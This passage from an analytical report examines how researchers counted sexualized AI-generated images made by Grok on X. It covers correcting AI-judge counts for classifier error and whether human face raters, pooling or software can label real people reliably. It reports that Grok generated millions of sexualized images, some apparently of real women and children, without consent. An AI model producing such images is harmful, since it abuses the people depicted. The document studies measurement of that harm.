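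The figures for sexual content are closer than they look. In Bouchaud's sample, 53% of the images showed minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the New York Times figure of at least 41%, although different AI models judged the images. CCDH's 65% is higher partly because it includes men and children and is based on a broader definition.

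The estimates also depend on the dates they cover. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed one day's images in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. According to Fortune (2026), she put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%.

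None of these percentages measures the number of victims. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it says it cannot separate edits of existing photographs from images Grok made from a text prompt alone. It also could not judge whether the people shown had consented, or whether an original was already sexual. CCDH's 3 million images would include pictures like the Grok image Musk shared of himself in a bikini, and bikini pictures of women who do not exist.

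Others dropped this qualification when they repeated the number. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, as does Shultz's policy brief on European politicians, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026). By contrast, AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked consent. Even Conger and colleagues call the images a "burst of nonconsensual images", although neither of their models classified images by consent.

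Requests are better evidence that someone targeted a real person, because the user usually refers to an existing picture. CIR found 1,168 requests to edit pictures of women, 98% of them sexualized, and 457 to edit pictures of men, 66% of them sexualized. Overall, about 89% of these requests were sexualized. But CIR searched by keyword, which made it more likely to find abusive requests, so the 89% cannot be applied to all requests. A count of requests also doesn't show whether Grok refused them, and it can include the same edit of the same photograph more than once, because several users could ask for it.

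### Whom did Gemini fail to recognize?

Bouchaud reports that Gemini identified public figures in 6% of the images, and infers that most of the rest probably showed "regular users and/or niche influencers". Gemini's answers alone cannot support that inference.

Gemini found no person in about 6% of the images and identified a public figure in another 6%. In the remaining 88%, or about 17,600 images, it detected a person but did not identify a public figure. That person could have been an ordinary X user, an influencer with a modest following, a politician Gemini failed to recognize, or a woman Grok invented. Gemini's output would be the same in each case, so a low recognition rate could mean that many of the images abused real private women or that many showed women who don't exist.

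People checked 100 of the images by hand, and their results matched the figures for attire and gender. A stranger can judge both by looking, but would have had to find the post a picture came from to confirm that an unnamed woman in it was a real X user.

The inference may still be right, because other evidence in the same report supports it. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person who summoned Grok had not written the original post. Common words in the image requests included "her", "put" and "remove". Users therefore seem to have often asked Grok to alter pictures that other people had posted. However, the percentages cover every mention of Grok, including ordinary questions, and image requests made up about a quarter or more of the mentions. Conger and colleagues add that some of the altered women appeared to be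 everyday users, and at least one woman publicly demanded that Grok delete a sexualized image of her.

This evidence comes from what users asked for and how the women responded, so it would be just as strong if Gemini had recognized 1% or 20% of the faces.

The 6% also covers all the images, sexual or not. The people Gemini named most often were Donald Trump, Musk and the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi, Diego Maradona and Pelé, and about a third of the more than 350 public figures were political. Bouchaud does not report how many of them appeared in minimal attire, so we can't tell from these data what share of the sexualized images showed celebrities.

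### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of sick people, and gave an adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this adjustment in a few steps.

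Let p be the true share of images that show a public figure, q the share that the judge labels as showing one, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity. The judge's positive labels are its correct ones plus its false alarms:

q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

AI Forensics did not publish Gemini's error rates for recognizing public figures in these images, so the rates below are hypothetical. If Gemini wrongly names a public figure in 1% of images without one (a specificity of 99%) and recognizes 80% of the public figures, the observed 6% becomes a corrected share of 0.05 / 0.79, or about 6.3%. If it recognizes only 20% of them, the corrected share is 0.05 / 0.19, or about 26%.

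| Hypothetical sensitivity | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 17.6% | 0% |

At 94% specificity the estimate is zero whatever the sensitivity, because false alarms alone would produce a 6% recognition rate in a set with no public figures. At 90% the formula gives a negative share. Edwards and colleagues explain that such an impossible result means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed figure, perhaps because they come from tests on unsuitable material.

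High specificity can't be assumed here. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, used a Gemini model to sort sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan, and found that a single copy often misclassified ordinary people as celebrities. They added a second copy to check the first one's answers. Some of AI Forensics' 6% could be the same kind of mistake, although the two groups used different versions of Gemini and different images.

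The formula also shows how much the estimate could change if different judges rated the same images. Suppose 6.3% of the images really show public figures. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would report about 6%. Raters from a country where few of these people are famous might recognize only 20% of them and, with the same specificity, would report about 2.2%. A judge with 80% sensitivity but only 94% specificity would report about 10.7%.

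### The correction cannot find private victims

A reader worried about abuse wants to know how many images show any real person, famous or not. The same judge has much lower sensitivity for that question. If it recognizes 80% of public figures and no private people, and a quarter of the real people shown are public figures, its sensitivity for real people is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. The corrected share is then about 26%, as in the bottom row of the table.

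But the "one in four" is an assumption about how many victims are private, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out, and the recognition labels are also compatible with one in ten. In that case, sensitivity would be 8%, and the corrected share would be 0.05 / 0.07, or about 71%.

The formula cannot be used for private people alone. A model that recognizes public figures should be no more likely to label a real but unknown woman a "public figure" than an invented one. Its sensitivity for private people then equals its false alarm rate, so s + t − 1 is zero and the evaluator would have to divide by zero. Rogan and Gladen would not have called such a procedure a test. Edwards and colleagues explain more generally that if a positive result is equally likely for true and false cases, the results contain no information about how many cases are true.

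Strangers would have the same difficulty, since they would need the original photograph or another record to tell whether the woman exists. Laws that protect anyone an acquaintance could identify would cover many of the women a panel of strangers would miss.

### What a margin of error leaves out

CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample of 20,000. The usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of that size is about ±0.7 percentage points, or roughly ±31,000 images in the estimated total of 3 million. That margin is small, but it accounts only for sampling error and assumes every label is correct.

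CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its AI judge, but not its sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell whether its total is too high or too low. If the score held in this sample, the true share of sexualized images could be anywhere from about 59%, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 72%, if they were all misses. Extended to all of Grok's images, that is a range of 2.7 to 3.3 million, about ten times as wide as the range from sampling alone. This still supports CCDH's conclusion that Grok made millions of sexualized images, but the range is too wide for the last digits of the published total, 3,002,712, to be meaningful.

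CCDH counted 101 sexualized images of children in the sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. People first checked that each person shown was clearly under 18. As with DALL·E 3, reviewers who see only the images that software flags cannot find the ones it missed.

To include the judge's errors, an evaluator needs a calibration set, meaning images with known answers on which to measure sensitivity and specificity. A small set adds uncertainty of its own. With n images in the main sample, m known positives and r known negatives in the calibration set, the variance that Edwards and colleagues give for the corrected share is:

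[q(1 − q)/n + s(1 − s)p²/m + t(1 − t)(1 − p)²/r] / (s + t − 1)²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating sensitivity and specificity. For an observed 6% in 20,000 images, the sampling margin before any correction is only about ±0.3 points. If the evaluator measured 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity on 100 known public figures and 100 other people, the corrected estimate would be 6.3%, with a margin of about ±2.4 points. About 90% of the variance would come from the specificity estimate, which is based on a single false alarm. With 20% sensitivity, the corrected estimate would be 26% ± 13 points. Collecting another million Grok images would barely narrow either range.

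An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much one error can change a corrected estimate. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. In the separate data used for calibration, the test had given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Without that one false positive, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

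Researchers who use AI models as judges have begun to adopt these methods. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI labels and gives intervals that account for calibration error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small, as it is for a judge that recognizes few of the people it should.

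*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, is a good example of how to report results from an imperfect judge. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. The study used these error rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different rates to get an interval. The paper acknowledges that this works only if the error rates are the same for all the pairs. Face recognition would badly violate that assumption, since a judge's sensitivity might be 95% for Donald Trump and zero for a schoolteacher.

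All the Grok counts above used public posts on X, and no formula can correct for the images they leave out. Users could also make images in private on Grok's own app and website, where, according to AI Forensics, the results could be far more explicit.

### How famous victims come to dominate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sexual deepfakes, 100 show celebrities and 900 show private women. Raters recognize 80 of the celebrities and, by coincidence, 9 of the private women, so celebrities make up about 90% of the identified victims but 10% of the actual ones. Every identification is correct, but the result is distorted because it leaves out the people nobody recognized.

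News coverage and research can add to this. Cui and colleagues argue that private victims attract less attention because they are spread thinly, their pictures circulate less, and the press seldom covers them. On the 4chan board they studied in early 2026, users posted images of 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. One celebrity appeared in 38 threads. Images of a private woman rarely left the thread where someone had requested them, so a researcher who sampled more visible sites would seldom find her.

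Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes in their data as showing non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work, and describe this as a shift toward ordinary people. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked. Earlier studies examined MrDeepFakes, a large site that allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule.

The 55.8% figure has the same weakness as AI Forensics' inference, because "non-celebrity" is the label for everyone the software fails to recognize, which can include invented women and obscure actors. The two-copy Gemini system was right on 88 of 100 hand-labeled images. If the same error rate applied throughout and every mistake went in one direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44%, short of a majority, or as high as 68%.

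The board's requests are much better evidence of private victims than an unfamiliar face in a finished picture is. Of 16,876 requests, 74.75% were for non-celebrities. A request usually came with an ordinary photograph of the target, and some of the people who made the images also asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. However, Cui and colleagues still relied on the Gemini system for many requests that did not name a celebrity.

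A researcher can avoid the problem of unrecognized faces by starting from a list of people, but then only people on the list can be counted as victims. Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU on 160 websites that host deepfake pornography and similar material. The search linked such material to 138 women, about one in fourteen of the women on the list, and to 9 men. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records.

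Searching by name from a known list of members of parliament makes it possible to calculate rates and compare men and women fairly, but it misses anyone outside parliament and any member whose picture circulates without her name. Shultz found more exposure among women in senior office and interprets this as a consequence of women's public standing. Senior women may well be targeted more, but people who post a picture of a minister are also more likely to recognize her and attach her name, which makes the picture easier to find in a name search.

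Surveys reach victims who aren't public figures by asking people about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The survey didn't rely on strangers to recognize victims, but it would have missed anyone who didn't know the images existed.

The survey's 2.2% is a share of people, while the Grok totals count images, and none of the Grok estimates includes the number of people depicted. Researchers were able to count people as well as videos on MrDeepFakes, where the targets were famous enough to identify by name. Conger and colleagues note that the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Three million Grok images could include hundreds of pictures of one woman and a single picture of another, and a count of images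 gives the first woman hundreds of times the weight of the second.

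## Can selection, pooling or training make raters reliable enough?

An evaluator who wants better labels can hire better raters, average several people's judgments, supply reference photographs, train the raters, or combine their answers with software. Averaging is among the best supported of these methods and costs little, but it works best with raters who are already good. With any of these methods, an evaluator would still need the original photographs to identify the unknown women in the Grok images.

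### Super-recognizers, examiners and students

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, tested seven super-recognizers and compared their results with those published for students and for forensic face examiners, who are trained to compare facial images for police and courts. One test used difficult pairs of photographs that showed the body as well as the face. In the other, participants did a task that passport officers also do, comparing a face with a list of similar faces picked out by software and deciding whether any showed the same person.

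| Test | Super-recognizers | Examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| Candidate list | 76% | 69% | 46% |

Super-recognizers clearly beat the students on both tests, but their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 26 examiners took the first test and about 8 took the second. The seven super-recognizers had approached the laboratory because they thought they were exceptionally good with faces, and they had to score at least 95% on the Glasgow test to take part. Even so, they got about a quarter of the candidate lists wrong.

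The same researchers then tested a larger sample on a professional proficiency test with 20 pairs of photographs. The 16 examiners scored 91.0%, the 37 super-recognizers 88.0% and the 106 novices 76.2%. These scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure how often a person rates a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair. Guessing would give 50%.

Examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognizers spent 1.1 hours, or about 3 minutes per pair. At 26 minutes per pair, one examiner would need about 435 hours to label 1,000 images. The crowdworkers in the NAMESAKES study took roughly seven seconds per public figure. Examiners would probably lose their advantage if they were rushed, because on another test they outperformed students when they had 30 seconds per pair but not when they had two seconds. Super-recognizers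 were already ahead after two seconds.

### How experts use a confidence scale

AUC measures how well a rater ranks the pairs, regardless of the response criterion. A rater could rank every pair correctly and still call all the lookalikes "same person". That matters in a filter test, where each image needs a yes or a no.

In the proficiency test, super-recognizers leaned strongly toward answering "same person", while examiners showed no significant leaning either way. Of the super-recognizers' errors, 31.8% were "same person" answers at one of the two highest confidence levels. Examiners made no errors of that kind. They answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognizers, and did so more often on the pairs that super-recognizers tended to get wrong.

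When likenesses are rare, false acceptances cause most of the error in a filter's measured recall, so labels from a super-recognizer who finds nearly every likeness could still make a good filter look poor. The evaluator could count only the most confident "same person" answers as likenesses, but this would help less than usual because many of the super-recognizers' mistakes were confident. Examiners are cautious, and if the evaluator discards the images they call "inconclusive", the remaining set is easier and the filter may look better than it is.

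Hahn, Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022), which reanalyzed data from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). In the 2018 study, 57 examiners and 13 super-recognizers rated 20 pairs of faces from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Examiners most often chose +2 for same-person pairs and −2 for different-person pairs, while super-recognizers most often chose +3 or −3.

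Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did. Their average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for nearby ratings, was 0.48, compared with 0.26 for super-recognizers. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (median AUC was 0.93 for examiners and 0.83 for super-recognizers), so an evaluator who judged them by agreement alone could overestimate the examiners' advantage. However, with only 13 super-recognizers, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

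### What a screening test predicts

Few evaluators will have access to examiners, so a more realistic plan is to give many candidates a face test and hire the best. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, measured how much this helps. They gave 114 students two standard face tests, a questionnaire about their ability with faces, and a realistic passport task in which they compared a passport applicant's photograph with four similar faces from a passport database. In half of the trials, one of the four was the applicant, photographed almost ten years earlier on average. The students repeated the passport task a week later with new faces.

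Students who scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first session were right 77.9% of the time in the second, compared with 70.5% for all students. Most of the gain came from fewer false matches, which fell from 20.8% to 13.1%, while correct matches rose only from 74.5% to 78.1%. The drop in false matches is the more useful improvement for an evaluator with few true likenesses. But many of the selected students still scored below the overall average in the second session.

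A student's first score on the passport task was the best predictor of their second, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.46 for the Glasgow test and 0.41 for a face memory test. The questionnaire predicted scores about as well as the memory test.

Memory tests are the usual way to find super-recognizers. In *When two fields collide*, Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) reviewed 25 studies and found that 20 used the same memory test for screening, while only 11 used any test of face perception. Matching two pictures on a screen requires little memory, so some of the people these studies selected may have been good at remembering faces rather than matching them.

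Stricter selection helps, but the evaluator has to test far more people. In *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023), Dunn, Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 Australian police employees with three tests. Only 15 people scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every test, while 54 reached that level when their scores were averaged. On the candidate-list test, the strictly selected group scored 73.4% and the broader group 65.4%. On a test that paired selfies with passport photographs, which is closer to what an image rater does, the difference was only about two or three points. Nobody had a perfect score on either test.

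Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, checked whether laboratory tests predict performance with real police material. Of 270 Berlin police officers, 68 met the laboratory criteria for super-recognizers, and as a group they outperformed the other officers on all five police tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would beat a randomly chosen other officer about 62% of the time on the test with the smallest advantage and about 83% on the test with the largest. Ramon and Vowels conclude that the laboratory tests are useful for groups but have limited sensitivity for individuals.

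Raters who are good at matching faces may not be good at identifying people by body or movement. Noyes, Hill and O'Toole (2018), in *Face recognition ability does not predict person identification performance*, tested 90 students. The students' scores on the Glasgow test were related to their scores on another face test, but not to how well they matched bodies or ways of moving. A rater who scores very well on face photographs may therefore be only average at identifying someone in a video where the face is turned away.

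These results favor screening raters with pictures similar to those in the evaluation. For example, an evaluator who plans to compare generated party scenes with passport photographs could screen raters with real party photographs of people whose identities are on record, including lookalikes.

### Averaging several judgments

If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

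10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. But raters often make the same mistakes, and extra votes cannot correct an error that everyone makes. The last column of the table assumes that every rater is wrong about the same 10% of the images. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, and errors on the other images are independent.

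| Number of raters | Majority correct if all errors are independent | Majority correct if everyone misjudges the same 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

When raters share errors, pooling even a thousand of them could not raise accuracy above 90%. Voting can also make some labels worse, as it would have on some Kent pairs. If an unusual angle gives each rater a 30% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

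Pooling could still bring a filter's measured recall much closer to its true recall. In the earlier example, the filter's true recall was 95%, but raters with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity produced a measured recall of 46%. With a majority vote of five such raters and independent errors, measured recall would be 88%. If 180 of the 9,000 images of other people showed lookalikes that fooled all five raters, measured recall would be about 77%.

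Balsdon's team tested pooling by averaging students' confidence ratings instead of counting votes, so that one confident rater could outweigh two hesitant ones. Averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen students raised the AUC on the passport task from 0.873 to 0.941. Averaging those of three high scorers gave 0.963. Pooling more than eight people brought almost no further gain.

A standard bell-curve model predicts an AUC of about 0.976 for three students whose errors are fully independent. The actual figure was lower, as expected if the students shared some errors. The leveling-off at eight people also suggests that the NAMESAKES study would have gained little by collecting more than nine ratings per pair from the same kind of crowdworkers.

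Some teams of three students did better in both sessions than their members' individual scores predicted. This pattern disappeared when Balsdon and colleagues measured performance with d′, which removes the effect of the response criterion. They suggest that a lenient rater and a strict one balance each other when their answers are averaged. A panel of only super-recognizers might not get this benefit, because super-recognizers tend to share a response bias.

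Large groups of weak raters cannot always replace good ones. In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, the median AUC on very hard pairs was 0.68 for single students, 0.88 for groups of ten students and 0.93 for single examiners. Groups of three super-recognizers or four examiners reached a median of 1.0. A score of 1.0 means that a group ranked all 12 same-person pairs above all 8 different-person pairs, but 20 pairs are too few to show that such a group would make no errors on thousands of images.

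Nineteen forensic laboratories took the proficiency test in teams of two to seven people and scored 97.4%, better than examiners working alone. Towler and colleagues do not know how the laboratories reached their decisions or what tools they used. Averaging the separate answers of two or three experts gave similar accuracy, so discussion may not have been necessary. Collecting answers separately is also safer for an evaluator, because a confident person cannot talk the others into a mistake.

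### Reference photographs

Strangers need something to compare a picture with, most conveniently a set of photographs beside it. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how reference images change people's judgments of generated pictures. Under three conditions, six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged pictures of landmarks, artistic styles and named things such as Spider-Man or a Tesla Cybertruck. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters.

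| What annotators did | Agreement (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Answered yes, no or unsure without references | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
| Answered yes or no with three reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| Rated similarity on a scale with three reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time without reference images, but only 2.5% of the time when they had reference images and yes-or-no questions. The researchers also drew smaller groups from the six annotators to see how many they needed. Agreement stabilized at about four annotators with reference images, but had not stabilized at six without them.

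Reference images reduce "unsure" answers enough to be an obvious choice. The evidence on agreement is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap and even the best result is moderate. The figure of four annotators is also less certain, because any two groups of four drawn from the same six people share at least two members, so their results will tend to be similar. A new set of six annotators might settle at a different level.

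Stable ratings can also be wrong. Eldesokey's team had no answer key for the pictures and measured only whether annotators agreed. If the retrieval software had supplied photographs of the wrong building, all six annotators might have confidently agreed on the wrong answer. The same could happen with faces if a web search for an obscure woman returned pictures of someone else with the same name.

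The study did not test whether raters can tell if a picture shows a particular real person. Spider-Man can be recognized by his costume and a Cybertruck by its outline, but a rater comparing two unfamiliar faces has to decide whether a difference in the jaw comes from a different person or a different camera angle. Three reference photographs should help more if they vary in age, lighting and expression, because people become familiar with a face by learning how it varies. Raters would still be matching a face they do not know, so fewer "unsure" answers would not prove that they can do the task.

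### Training people to compare faces

Examiners match faces better than students do, but that does not prove their training made them better. People with a talent for faces may be more likely to choose the job and stay in it. Hahn and colleagues say their comparison could not determine the role of training or experience, because all the examiners had training and none of the super-recognizers did.

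Direct evidence on training is mixed. Balsdon and colleagues cite experiments in which people got better at matching unfamiliar faces after training, and others in which they improved after working with someone better at the task. But Sydney's passport officers were barely better than students despite their short course.

Training might be more useful for changing how raters use the response scale. Examiners seem to have learned to answer "inconclusive" on hard pairs. They do not seem to have learned this from police work alone, since the police super-recognizers in the proficiency test leaned even more strongly toward "same person" than the civilian ones. Nobody has shown that super-recognizers can learn this caution, and Towler's team lists it as a question for future research.

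### Training people to spot AI faces

Two recent studies trained people for a different task, telling photographs of real people from faces made by StyleGAN, a family of face generators. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then practiced on ten faces and learned after each one whether they were right. The session took about five minutes.

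Without training, super-recognizers correctly identified 41% of the generated faces as "not real", and ordinary participants about 30%. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection*, separate groups who had the training identified 64% and 51%. People could also score higher by answering "not real" more often, so Gray's team also asked people to pick the generated face from a pair, where suspecting every face would not help. Training improved performance there too, by similar amounts for super-recognizers and ordinary participants. The researchers infer that super-recognizers had been using cues other than flaws, since they should have gained less if they had already been looking for them.

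Earlier attempts to improve accuracy had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which advice and feedback raised accuracy by about 10%, and another in which three kinds of training produced no statistically significant improvement.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) based the training on people's overall impression of a face instead of its flaws. StyleGAN faces tend to look more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. As Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, 45 participants saw faces labeled as real or generated and rated them on these qualities, in six blocks of 96 trials. Nobody told them which qualities to expect in which faces. Afterward, their average accuracy had nearly doubled, and a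 few people were almost perfect.

The method may not work on other kinds of generated faces, and its benefits may not last. Dawel, quoted in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, says the team still needs to test both. Newer image generators can start from a photograph of a real person and may keep that person's distinctive features.

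Neither study shows that training improves identity matching, because the generated faces didn't depict real people and participants never had to decide whom a face showed. Spotting generated faces doesn't help with labeling in a test of an image generator, since every output is synthetic.

The training could even make identity labels worse. A rater who has learned that unusual symmetry can be a sign of a generated face may reject a generated picture of an actor because it looks artificial, even though everyone would recognize him. The warnings about blended passport photographs in the experiment Robertson's team described may have had a similar effect. Evaluators could reduce this risk by telling raters that all the images are generated and that they should judge only resemblance.

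### Combining people with software

The 2018 study was an early test of whether examiners and face recognition software are more accurate together. Phillips's team rescaled each program's similarity scores to match the human scale and averaged them with people's ratings. On the same 20 pairs, the four programs' AUCs ranged from 0.68 for the oldest (2015) to 0.96 for the newest (2017). Combining one examiner with the newest program produced a median AUC of 1.0 and was more accurate than combining two examiners. Combining an examiner with the 2015 program did not improve accuracy.

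Five years later, Towler and colleagues found the same advantage with 10 newer programs. Combinations of people and software had AUCs between 92% and 99%, and almost always beat combinations of people alone or software alone. This may be because people and software make different errors. Among pairs of photos of different people, those that human raters judged more alike tended to get lower similarity scores from software (an average correlation of −0.19). The test had only seven such pairs, so this figure is imprecise.

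Software has since become so good at matching ordinary photographs that people may have little to add. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), research software correctly judged all 80 pairs of the Kent test and another hard test. That accuracy does not carry over to generated faces. ArcFace, for example, gave high scores to InSwapper's face swaps, which tended to keep the wrong jawline. A person might correct such errors, but none of these experiments tested combined judgments on generated faces.

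All of these gains came from averaging answers that people and software had given separately. The results are worse when people see the software's answer before making their final decision. Hua's team showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two to ten seconds each. Participants judged each pair, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

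The verdicts raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But anyone who had copied every verdict would have scored 92.3%, so people must have overruled many correct ones. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell after people saw the verdict. People who had described their first answer as a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

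Other experiments found a similar influence. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, labelling a pair of faces "same" or "different" changed how certain people were about the pair but not how well they could tell faces apart. Volunteers said they trusted a computer's identifications more than a person's, but labels from either source influenced them equally. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that software's verdicts swayed people more when the faces were masked. People may rely on software most when the picture is hardest to judge, which is also when the software is more likely to be wrong.

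*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that a relatively skilled group became more accurate with the system's verdicts than either they or the system had been alone. Even with the verdicts, the average participant did worse than the system alone.

These findings raise a doubt about evaluations in which people check software's labels. If the human reviewers for DALL·E 3 could see the names GPT-4 had given the faces, they may have accepted some they would not have suggested themselves. An evaluator can avoid this by hiding the software's answer, recording each person's judgment and combining the results afterward.

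Hiding the answer does not help if the filter under test makes the same mistakes as the software in the reference standard. Towler's team found little benefit in averaging several programs and attributes this to the programs' similar designs and training data. Even a program from another company may therefore miss the same likenesses as the filter. Adding its scores to the raters' answers could then make the filter's recall look higher than it is.

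## Can an evaluation get its ground truth without strangers' face judgments?

Better raters and larger panels improve the labels, but the raters are still matching faces they do not know. An evaluator can instead record whose photograph went into each request, ask people who know the face, or estimate everyone's errors statistically without treating any label as correct.

### Recording what went into each request

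In the simplest version, volunteers supply photographs and the evaluator logs which photograph or name went into each request, which doesn't require anyone to look at a face. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok on one another's pictures did this informally.

Few image collections meet the consent requirement. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares its own collection with 27 others and finds that only four mention consent. The people in NAMESAKES did not explicitly agree to be included either. Alper and colleagues offer to remove anyone who asks and point out that everyone included is a public figure with openly licensed photographs, a defense that would not cover private people.

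Using invented people avoids the consent problem and can provide controls. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, gave 400 synthetic faces made-up names, addresses, health records and criminal histories. They trained a model on these records, made it unlearn 5% of the people, and tested whether it could still answer questions about those people. To check that the model did not already know the answers, they first asked it 20 questions about each of 100 faces, and 3.4% of the information matched by chance. The main reason for not using real faces, given in *CLEAR* (2024), a similar benchmark, is that a model may have seen them before the test.

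These benchmarks need no face judgments because the answer is a phone number or a diagnosis. An image generator, however, outputs another face, and the log does not record whether it still resembles the volunteer. When Ren and colleagues repeatedly edited pictures with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, average ArcFace similarity to the real person fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits, even though the starting pictures showed the right person.

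Selecting test images can also bring face judgments back into an evaluation. *VETO* (2026), a study of tools that protect pictures from AI editing, used only generated source images, partly to avoid involving real people. Two of the researchers still reviewed every candidate image and discarded those in which the person was not recognizable enough for the edit.

An invented face may also look like somebody by chance. *FaceKit* (2026) has a useful control for this. Its developers trained a generator on photographs of patients with rare diseases and tested whether the output revealed those patients. They compared the training photographs with 4,746 synthetic faces and with 957 real photographs of 661 other patients. Some of the other patients will resemble a training photograph by coincidence, so the developers required only that software flag the synthetic faces as matches no more often than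 the real ones. An evaluator of a likeness filter could similarly count how often judges "recognize" a volunteer in faces that had nothing to do with her.

### Asking people who know the face

Jenkins and Kerr (2013), in *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, used acquaintances as judges of extremely poor pictures. They photographed eight volunteers with a 39-megapixel camera and enlarged the reflections of bystanders in the volunteers' eyes. A whole reflected face covered about 322 pixels. Judges compared each reflection with a university ID photograph of either the same person or the most similar-looking student among 108. Sixteen classmates were right 84% of the time, and 16 strangers were right 71% of the time.

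In a second experiment, ten people who had known Jenkins for 18 years on average saw reflections of him and five men they had never met, and named anyone they could identify. Nine named Jenkins. The group also made a wrong identification 5 of the 50 times they saw an unfamiliar face, a false alarm rate of 10%. But because most of the faces were unfamiliar, 5 of the 14 identifications were wrong. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 10 for the wrong identifications and 7.9 for the correct ones.

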